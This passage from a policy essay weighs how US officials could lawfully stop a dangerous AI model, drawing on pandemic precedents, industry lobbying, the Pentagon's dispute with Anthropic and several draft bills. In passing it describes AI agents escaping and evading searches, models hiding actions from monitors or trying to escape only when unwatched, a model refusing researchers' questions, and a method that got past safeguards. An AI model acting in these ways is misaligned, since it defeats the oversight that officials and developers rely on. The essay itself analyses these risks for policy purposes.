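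By contrast, *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that an unnecessary hurricane evacuation had little influence on whether residents of the South Carolina coast left for a later storm. In 1996 officials ordered people to leave the coast before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast less than two months later. People seem to forgive a rare false alarm about a large danger they can follow on the news more readily than frequent false alarms.

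The swine flu pandemic of 2009 is a closer comparison, because governments declared an emergency and the disease turned out milder than they had feared. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population. Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues found that the share of French adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from under 10 per cent in 2005 to 38 per cent in 2010. Besides the false alarm, rumours about side effects and anger about the cost probably contributed to this rise.

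Cato's own examples are weaker evidence. Programmers spent years correcting Y2K faults before January 2000, so the lack of disasters does not show that the warnings were wrong. However, countries that had prepared much less also had few problems. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, found no strong evidence of misuse and released it. If that episode made people complacent about AI, the effect had worn off by 2026.

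Officials who issued storm warnings and ran vaccination campaigns also asked people to do something burdensome. Sanders asked nothing of the public in his speech, and he had no power to declare an emergency. The June 2026 order is a better candidate for a damaging false alarm, because it took tools away from customers based on evidence that many security professionals thought was weak. If officials issued several such orders, companies would fight the next one harder and judges might trust the government less.

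The earlier example of a doubtful test result, which used invented figures, suggests how much loss of credibility officials could tolerate. In that example, an order given after an alarm would avert half the possible loss, but it would be worth giving as long as it averted more than 12 per cent. False alarms would have to reduce the order's effectiveness by about three quarters before officials should stop using it. This margin would be far smaller if the possible loss were smaller or the test less reliable.

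### Agreement in the three cases

In the hospital case, people would probably agree on the danger within days. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll, 73 per cent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, already saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. People would then argue about the remedy, as they did in April 2020, and more bitterly if switching off a popular model did not stop the attacks.

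Escaped AI agents that had done no damage might not change public opinion, just as the incidents of summer 2026 apparently did not. Officials could still act, because they would need cooperation from cloud companies rather than from the public. They would run into difficulty weeks later if the search for the agents had found little and legislators had to decide whether to renew the emergency power.

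In the test-result case, the public might not know there was anything to agree about. The developer could obey an order that had no public support, but the official who gave it would struggle to defend it if experts disagreed about the test. The Cato Institute argues that neither public anxiety nor a company's internal warning should be enough for an emergency declaration without independent scrutiny. Confirmation of the result by outside testers would help the official justify the order, and it would be far easier to get than agreement among researchers about the future of AI.

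## Industry resistance, industry support and the government's own interest

A company may fight an order to stop its model even after outside testers confirm a dangerous result. Critics of the COVID-19 precedent expect this fight to be harder than any that governors faced in 2020. They argue that a few firms would bear the cost of an AI order while everybody shared the benefit, and that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. This is a good argument about passing a new law, but a weaker one about enforcing an order. It also leaves out the government's own interest. The government buys AI, wants to stay ahead of China, and has already used an emergency declaration to help supply the industry with electricity.

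### Olson's theory of small groups

The economist Mancur Olson set out the theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He considered people who all want the same thing, such as the repeal of a tax, and who will all enjoy it whoever does the work. Each would prefer to leave the campaigning to the others. One of them will pay for a campaign alone only if

F × V > C

where *V* is what success is worth to the whole group, *F* is that member's share of it, and *C* is the cost of the campaign. In a small group, one member's share may be large enough. In a large group *F* is tiny, so perhaps nobody acts even when *V* is many times *C*.

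Suppose an order to stop a model would cost one developer $4 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage to 130 million households. The developer would gain by spending $50 million on lawyers and lobbyists if that reduced the chance of the order by more than 1.25 percentage points. Each household would have about $150 at stake and could not noticeably change the odds. The developer is therefore far more likely to hire lobbyists, even though the households together have five times as much at stake.

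Olson knew that large groups sometimes organise anyway. Trade unions and farmers' associations attracted members with benefits that outsiders could not get, such as cheap insurance, and could then spend the members' fees on lobbying. Many of the businesses that lost money in the pandemic already belonged to associations like these.

### Who paid for the pandemic orders

American restaurants and bars lost about 5.5 million jobs in April 2020. That October the Tavern League of Wisconsin, an association of bar owners, sued over a limit on indoor gatherings, and the state's supreme court ruled the limit unlawful the following April. Restaurants also obtained a federal relief fund of $28.6 billion. Most restaurant and bar owners ran small businesses, and on a simple reading of Olson they should have been too weak politically to get these results. Landlords' and small employers' associations brought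 the cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court blocked the eviction ban and the vaccine-or-test rule.

Religious groups had less money at stake but still challenged pandemic limits all the way to the Supreme Court. In May 2020 the Court refused by one vote to lift California's limits on worship. In November, after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a Catholic diocese and Orthodox Jewish groups persuaded the Court, again by one vote, to block New York's limits of 10 or 25 people at a service.

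Large companies also resisted. Elon Musk reopened Tesla's Californian car factory in May 2020 against the county's order, after suing the county and threatening to move the company's headquarters. The county agreed to a reopening plan within days. Meat-packing is more like AI, because four companies handled about 85 per cent of American beef cattle. In late April, as outbreaks closed plants, Tyson Foods warned in full-page newspaper advertisements that the food supply chain was breaking. Two days later, Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act to keep meat plants open. A House subcommittee later reported that Tyson's lawyers had written an early draft of such an order. It also reported that at least 269 workers at the five largest meat companies had died of COVID-19 in about the first year of the pandemic.

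Some concentrated industries therefore did resist during the pandemic, and one of them got the government to use an emergency power in its favour. Other industries gained. Amazon's annual profit rose from $11.6 billion to $21.3 billion in 2020 as people shopped from home. An order against one AI model would similarly send its customers to competitors, who would have little reason to help fight the order unless they expected similar orders against their own models.

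### Campaign money and the power to block a law

AI companies and their investors funded groups on opposite sides of AI regulation in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Public First, whose funders include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Olson's theory predicts that a group seeking stricter rules for everyone's benefit will struggle to raise money, but Public First outspent Leading the Future.

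The results are hard to interpret. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the competitive races where AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money and found that the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve with results by the next morning. However, much of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, and the AI groups did not share a goal.

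Leading the Future had its best-known success in a New York primary in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, who lost. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the campaign that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that by the autumn both networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections. Democrats who campaigned against the technology industry did well.

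The industry's money did not protect it from voters, but it may still help block legislation. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Opponents of a bill therefore need only 41 senators, or a president willing to veto it. Olson's argument weakens the COVID-19 comparison most here. Governors in 2020 used laws that legislators had passed long before, when few businesses had reason to object. Congress would have to write a power to stop an AI model while the companies that might be subject to it scrutinized the bill.

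The industry's economic importance also gives it influence. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of the US economy but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of 2025. He cautioned that other sectors would probably have grown faster without that investment. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq, raising $81.3 billion in the largest flotation in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Because the public can now own Anthropic's shares, an order against one of its models could reduce the value of ordinary people's savings.

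That would make officials hesitate, though it did not stop them in 2020. The main American share index fell by a third between 19 February and 23 March of that year, and governors went on closing businesses. They could justify the closures because hospitals were filling up. An official whose only evidence was a test result would find it much harder to defend even a small fall in share prices.

### Enforcing an order against one company

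Once a lawful power exists, the government can enforce it more easily when only a few firms are involved. Anthropic complied with the June 2026 order within hours, whereas the stay-at-home orders needed millions of people to cooperate. It would be easy to notice a company still selling a forbidden model, but harder for an official to detect that the company was using it internally.

A company can still delay by suing, lobbying the president or disputing the evidence, most of which is in its own records. But it also needs the government's goodwill for contracts, export permissions and access to electricity. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026 over a decision that excluded it from military work, but chose to negotiate over the June order.

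Orders that are easy to enforce can also make mistakes harder to notice. During the pandemic, governors could tell from widespread disobedience that people had stopped accepting an order. A mistaken order to one company produces no such signal, so the fewer firms an order covers, the more the public depends on courts and legislators to notice that it is a bad one.

### Companies that ask for limits

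Some of the firms that critics expect to resist have asked for restrictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law that would require frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast they could use AI to build better AI.

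Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposal would let regulators block a release, a training run or even the internal use of a model if they found the risk unacceptable. Companies would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successors, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. That kind of agency would also decide which capability thresholds should trigger restrictions, as Amodei gave no figures. This would mostly be ordinary regulation, but the power to block a model would let regulators stop one in the test-result case, which no US emergency statute clearly allows now.

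Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic had also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period.

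The same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would let developers pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, and they want shared standards so that cautious companies do not lose out. OpenAI says its own pause in September came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The statement is less specific than Amodei's about enforcement. UA.News notes that it does not describe the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

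A company can sincerely want a rule that it will not follow alone. If two developers would both prefer to spend three more months on safety, but each expects to lose customers if only it waits, neither will wait. A law that binds both would give them the extra time. An agreement between them might do the same, but it could break competition law. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The antitrust defence in the Defense Production Act might protect the companies if the president approved their agreement.

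A leading company may also welcome a rule because it hurts smaller rivals. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in 2025, calling its warnings about AI a "regulatory capture" strategy based on fear. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about the November essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that incumbents would write rules suited to companies with large legal teams, and that Amodei had not said how to control the officials who held the kill switch.

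The charge of regulatory capture is plausible but unproven. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups. But he would let a regulator set the boundary, so lobbyists could later persuade it to move the line. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that capture is likely here, because it normally happens slowly and in private, and business loses influence over an issue once the public is paying attention. Reed Albergotti of Semafor suggests a more ordinary motive. Each generation of models costs far more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how the laboratories will earn a profit. Anthropic's share price rose on the day the essay came out.

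Other companies have less to gain from slowing down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Amodei and Altman's view that the industry needs to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train models, so fewer training runs would mean fewer orders. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

Companies calling for restraint have also kept developing AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month as Amodei's essay, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Amodei still considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races to lead the field so that it can set an example on safety, but in doing so encourages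 other companies to race.

A company that supports rules in general may not accept a particular order. Anthropic disputed the evidence against Fable 5 in June, and it may have been right. But developers will probably dispute the evidence in many real cases, including some in which they are wrong.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according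 to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Companies that disagree about slowing down could all sign the accord because it commits none of them to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant positive step. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law, names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The accord's four layers of control operate inside the company or under contract to it, and none gives an official the power to stop a model.

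The accord could still help in an emergency if the auditors were good. An official would find it much easier to act on a warning that a company's board had received from the company's own auditor. But the board could keep the warning to itself, since the four layers do not include a report to the government.

### Models that an order cannot reach

An order to an American company has no direct effect on a foreign developer, or on a model whose weights anyone can download. Officials can tell a website to remove the weights, but they cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Many of the strongest Chinese models were free to download. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the American lead was rarely more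 than six to twelve months.

These estimates suggest how long an order could be useful. If a model with the same dangerous ability will be freely available in seven months, a 30-day stop leaves about six months of warning, and a seven-month stop leaves none. The government would only gain time, which is valuable if somebody uses it, for example to repair the flaws in hospital software that the model can exploit. The extra time is much less valuable if the danger is a weapon design that nobody can quickly prepare a defence against.

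The lag can change, because developers that rely on distilling stronger models might slow down too if the leaders stopped releasing new ones. The average lag across many tests is also a poor guide to the lag in any one ability. A Chinese model may be a year behind in biology but only weeks behind in finding software flaws.

Like AI, a virus crossed borders whatever one government ordered, but no government wanted more of it. Trump objects to slowing AI because China would gain an advantage, and an order that stopped American companies for many months could well have that effect. An order to hold one model for a month would help China much less. Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports to China and on its remote use of data centres, which would slow Chinese developers directly. Those controls would not affect model weights already in circulation.

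### The energy emergency

The US government has a stake in AI that it never had in the virus. Trump declared a national energy emergency under the National Emergencies Act on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. One reason he gave was that new technology would need much more energy. Three days later he told business leaders at Davos that he would use emergency powers to get power plants for AI approved quickly.

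In April 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures for energy projects on public land. They were meant to shorten reviews that had taken up to a year to 14 days, and those that had taken about two years to 28 days. The emergency declaration covered oil, gas, coal and uranium but left out wind and solar power. In May the Energy Department used a separate emergency power over electricity supply to keep a coal-fired power station in Michigan running, days before its owner planned to close it.

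Democrats in the Senate tried to end Trump's energy emergency in February 2025 and lost by 52 votes to 47. Fifteen states sued in May, arguing that the country was producing record amounts of energy and that Trump had invented the emergency to avoid environmental law. The declaration shows how a president can use the National Emergencies Act, which doesn't define "emergency", to help an industry build faster. A president could in theory also declare an AI emergency under the Act while the energy emergency was still in force, using one to speed up data centres and the other to restrict what runs in them.

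Officials had interests of their own in the pandemic too. On 6 March 2020, Trump said he would rather leave the passengers of an infected cruise ship on board, because "I like the numbers being where they are". He faced an election that year, which gave him a reason to play down the virus. In an AI crisis, a president could also want the government to buy the technology and have more of it than China, which was not true of the virus.

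### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It later asked for assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company comply. On 3 March he instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let him bar its products from military contracts.

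Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised suppliers out of government systems, but they define the risk differently. Section 3252 of the military code concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". This difference is why Anthropic won in one court and lost in another:

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
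|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply chain act of 2018 |
| Decision | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, the dispute was about a contract term |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against this designation | This designation stays in force |

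The appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act also required malice.

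The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the 2018 act requires before an exclusion. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority treated this as harmless error. That should worry anyone who expects procedural safeguards to restrain an AI emergency power. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

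The designation is a purchasing decision and doesn't stop anybody outside military contracting from using Claude. A government may choose its suppliers, and military commanders have good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let officials use the act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

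In March 2026 one part of the administration punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to the use of its models. In June another part stopped two models because it thought their safeguards were too weak. Each position is defensible, but together they show that officials could use a broad power over AI models to weaken safeguards as well as to strengthen them. Emergency powers did not raise this concern in the 2020 pandemic, because health officials had no interest in making the virus more useful. An emergency law for AI could reduce the danger by letting officials stop a model but not order its developer to change what the model refuses to do.

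### Who would resist in the three cases

In the hospital case, the developer would damage its reputation by fighting an order while patients were in danger. It might still deny that the attackers had used its model. The beneficiaries would be easier to organise than Olson's theory suggests, because hospitals and their insurers have powerful lobbies.

The company whose agents had escaped would want them found, preferably without publicity, so it would object more to a duty to disclose the escape than to an order to help with the search. Cloud companies might hesitate too, since they would have to search their customers' servers and some have invested in the developers. But investors may still speak up, as Amazon did when it warned about Fable 5.

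An order based on a test result could meet the strongest resistance from developers or none. A developer that doubted the result would lose revenue over a harm nobody had seen. One that accepted the result might ask for the order, as long as it also bound any rival with a similar model. The government's interests would also be divided if the test showed an exceptional ability to break into networks. Officials responsible for hospitals would want the model stopped, intelligence agencies might want to use it, and the president would have to choose.

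## When an AI emergency would end, and proposals to write the power in advance

An official who stops an AI model must later decide when to let it run again. Critics of the COVID-19 precedent expect this to be harder than ending a health emergency, because infections fall while a model keeps its abilities. They are right about the abilities, but many AI incidents could still have a clear end. Several recent proposals would establish an emergency power for AI in advance, and some would make orders expire on a set date. The record of other emergencies suggests that an expiry date helps but is not enough.

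### What ended the COVID-19 emergencies

Legislators who give an official emergency powers assume they will soon have time to make the rules themselves again. If the emergency never ends, the official keeps making rules alone.

COVID-19 fitted this assumption only loosely, because the virus stayed, though it did much less harm once people had some immunity. US regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, and weekly deaths fell from roughly 25,000 in January 2021 to about 1,000 in May 2023. The emergency ended because Congress voted to end one declaration and the health department let another expire. No law had set a death count at which it had to end.

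Officials do not always choose to end an emergency. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The health department declared its opioid emergency in October 2017 and was still renewing it in 2025. An expiry date means an official has to sign a renewal to keep the emergency in force, but that is easy to do while the problem remains.

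### Why the danger can outlast the order

If a test shows that a model can break into hospital networks without help, switching it off does not stop other developers from building one that can do the same. Rasser wrote in July 2026 that other American companies were close to matching Claude Mythos 5 and that Chinese companies might not be far behind. If somebody steals or publishes the weights, the government has few options left because, as Wasil and colleagues write, nobody can "unrelease" them.

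The same question arises when the developer releases its next model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 within about five months of the order against Fable 5, so an order that names one model can become pointless in months. A government could instead issue an order against every model with a certain ability, but that order might never end and would cover more companies each year.

The June 2026 order lasted only eighteen days because officials came to treat the problem as a product fault. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic built a filter against one method of getting past the safeguards. The underlying model was still as good at hacking as it had been when the controls began, so officials would have had no reason to lift them if they had defined the emergency as that ability.

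Better defenses could reduce the danger from an AI model, much as vaccines reduced the danger from COVID-19. Once hospitals repair the software flaws that a model exploits, the same model is less dangerous to them. WHO ended its COVID-19 emergency on similar grounds, when ordinary health services could manage the disease. But the repairs have to happen while the order is in force, and some dangers, such as a new weapon design, may have no quick repair.

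The loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe does not end with a return to normal. They propose that the government halt the model's development within 48 hours, secure its weights and call a meeting of AI and national security experts. They speculate that over the following weeks to years, the United States would probably nationalise the development of such systems and seek an agreement with China. Those would be permanent decisions about who may build AI, and an official should not be able to make them by renewing an emergency order.

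### Incidents that end and conditions that last

An official could tell an emergency from a lasting condition by trying to write down, on the day of the order, an observable fact that would end the order. Examples are "the reported method no longer gets past the safeguards" and "the hospitals have reopened and installed the repair". If the official can honestly write only "when AI is safe", the problem is a lasting condition, and Congress should deal with it through ordinary law, for example by requiring tests before every release.

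In the hospital case, the closures can end, but AI-run attacks will not go away. The test-result case can end if the developer adds a safeguard that outside testers cannot defeat. It can also end badly, when so many other models have the same ability that holding one back achieves nothing.

The escaped-agents case has an obvious end, when no copies are running, but nobody can prove that it has been reached. Epidemiologists have the same problem with Ebola, so WHO declares an outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest usual incubation period.

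AI agents have no incubation period, but officials could base a waiting period on how good their searches are. Say they think at first that there is an even chance that a copy survives. After *n* searches that find nothing, the chance is

mⁿ ÷ (1 + mⁿ)

where *m* is the probability that a single search misses a surviving copy. If each weekly search misses half the time, six clean weeks bring the chance down to about 1.5 per cent. If each search misses nine times in ten, the chance after six clean weeks is still 35 per cent, and it takes 37 weeks to get below 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a copy does something a search can detect. A copy that sat idle for a year would defeat it.

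Officials might prefer to end an AI emergency when incident reports fall, as they did with infections in the pandemic. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about one of the bills in Congress, gives a good reason for caution. A developer under pressure to report every escape could train its models to stop trying to escape, or could end up with models that try only when nobody is watching, and reports would fall in both cases.

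### How states limited their governors

State legislatures mostly addressed how to end an emergency after they had lived through one. Michigan's supreme court acted first. In October 2020 it ruled 4–3 that the 1945 law behind Governor Gretchen Whitmer's orders gave her too much of the legislature's power, because it set no time limit and required little more than that her orders be reasonable and necessary. All seven justices agreed that she could not use a newer emergency law after the legislature had refused to extend her declaration. Within days, the state's health director reissued many of the restrictions under public health law, which the ruling had left available.

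In Pennsylvania, a governor's disaster declaration used to last 90 days, and the governor could renew it alone. After the legislature voted in June 2020 to end the COVID-19 declaration, the state's supreme court held that Governor Tom Wolf could veto the resolution. In May 2021 voters approved constitutional amendments that limit a declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and that let the legislature end one without the governor's signature.

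That cap soon ended an emergency declared over an ongoing condition rather than a single incident. Wolf had declared a disaster over opioid addiction in January 2018 and kept renewing the declaration. In August 2021 the legislature declined to extend it, and it lapsed. Addiction had not ended, but any further measures had to go through ordinary legislation.

Kentucky and Ohio passed their limits on emergency powers in early 2021 over their governors' vetoes. Under Kentucky's law, emergency orders that restrict schools, businesses or worship expire after 30 days unless legislators extend them. Ohio limited a state of emergency to 90 days without an extension and allowed legislators to cancel health orders. The Cato Institute calls reforms of this kind reactive and "unnecessarily partisan" because they came after governors had used the powers. This criticism is a fair reason to write limits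 for AI emergencies before anyone knows which party's governor will face them.

### Emergency powers as a routine tool

Congress has not made the same change for presidents, who can still veto a vote to end a national emergency. A bipartisan bill in the previous Congress would have ended every national emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to keep it, but it failed to advance, according to ABC News' *The 911 presidency*.

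According to a June 2025 Associated Press count cited in the same article, 30 of the first 150 executive orders of President Donald Trump's second term cited some emergency power or authority, a far higher rate than under his recent predecessors. He had invoked IEEPA, the foreign-threats law, 21 times, as often as Barack Obama did in his whole first term. John Yoo, who helped expand presidential powers as a lawyer in George W. Bush's administration, said that presidents now use emergency powers to fill the gap left when Congress does not act.

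The count shows that a president now takes little political risk in declaring an emergency. It does not show that the 30 orders were improper, because presidents of both parties use IEEPA for ordinary sanctions, and an order can cite an emergency power as one authority among several. A new AI power with a loose trigger would add to the powers presidents already use when Congress is slow to act, and Congress has been slow on AI.

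### Proposals for a power written in advance

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) took no side on whether the June order was wise. It argued in a commentary that Congress should legislate as soon as possible because officials had improvised with laws not designed for frontier models and had given the company no due process.

In an October 2026 Cato Institute article on AI emergencies, Kevin Frazier worries mainly about governors. Many state laws cover any "man-made" disaster and let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer property. Frazier would require objective findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and every renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list which emergency tools a governor may use for AI.

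Rasser wants Congress to create a federal review agency that would have 72 hours to check a credible report of an acute threat. It could then impose a temporary order, and would have to publish a written determination within 30 days, after independent validation. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. A developer might only have to repair a narrow flaw and watch for misuse, while a high-risk ability behind weak safeguards would justify temporary restrictions.

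Rasser's scale would have given officials more choices in June, but it would not have settled the argument. Anthropic would have called the problem a narrow flaw, and the White House would have called it a dangerous ability behind a broken safeguard.

Members of Congress have written several bills, of which the FRONTIER Act most directly addresses how an AI emergency would end. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, so the secretary could restrict a model for about four and a half months before having to make a new finding. Each order would have to state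 the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk had passed.

The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a second bill the same month, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a model after certain incidents. These include the model concealing its actions from a monitoring system, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would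 have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

Anthropic has been lobbying for its own draft bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, which cites Politico. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt a release. This would protect developers more than any of the other plans. The process need not be slow, since federal judges can issue a temporary order within a day, but the judge would have to assess a technical claim at short notice.

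| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Deadlines | Powers | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier (states) | Objective findings, possibly from an independent technical body | Governor, then legislature | Lapses after about 14 days without a vote | Only tools listed for AI incidents | New vote and evidence for each renewal |
| Rasser | Credible, acute threat | New federal agency | 72-hour review, written determination in 30 days | From a repair to temporary restrictions | Independent validation, then courts |
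| Wasil and colleagues | Red lines set in response plans | President and senior advisers | First steps within 48 hours, no end date | Plans, with no new legal power spelled out | Regular drills |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Restrict development, release or internal use | Hearing, courts, reports to Congress |
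| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident outside testing | Homeland security secretary | No expiry date | From slowing a model to shutting it down | Reconsideration, then appeals court |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Federal judge | Assessor reports within 72 hours | Halt a release | Judge decides before the order |

None of these is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in September that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, did not want to rush AI legislation. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

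In November, the same month California's officials proposed their shutdown power, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, criticizes the published summaries for not specifying what evidence would justify using either power. It adds that a shutdown order is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure or knows which other systems depend on the model. Wasil and colleagues recommend drills for the same reason.

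### Narrow triggers and broad ones

A narrow trigger may not cover the next kind of danger. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, but Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the attack might not have triggered the bill's emergency power. The incidents listed in the bill must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Government lawyers could argue that the test was over once the models reached the open internet, but they would have to argue this during the emergency.

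The FRONTIER Act has a different gap. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model helps somebody make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. If hundreds of banks relied on the same faulty model and its mistakes froze payments, the damage could easily pass $1 billion. But nobody would have misused the model, and it would still be under control, so the commerce secretary would probably have no power to act.

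A broad trigger would cover the banks, but officials could also use it for other purposes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that a government shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an incident. The Associated Press count and the Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic for limiting what its models would do both support his worry about misuse. His prediction that the power would rarely stop anything is harder to assess, since Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours.

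In *Clarity Before Crisis*, Menon (2026) discusses the same choice in financial regulation. The Federal Reserve may lend in "unusual and exigent" circumstances, which the law does not define. In 2008 it used this power to rescue the insurer AIG with $85 billion and took a 79.9 per cent stake in the company, although the law did not clearly allow it to buy one. The scholar Samer Saffarini had argued that stricter judges would discourage officials from stretching the law in this way. Menon replies that courts usually rule after the crisis has passed, and that officials who fear losing in court may do nothing when they ought to act. Menon wants Congress to define, before the next crisis, the trigger, the tools and officials' duty to explain themselves.

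The Defense Production Act shows how Congress can write a power in advance without listing the events that would trigger it. Before the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. The same test can apply to steel, masks or computer chips, so Congress did not have to predict which would run short.

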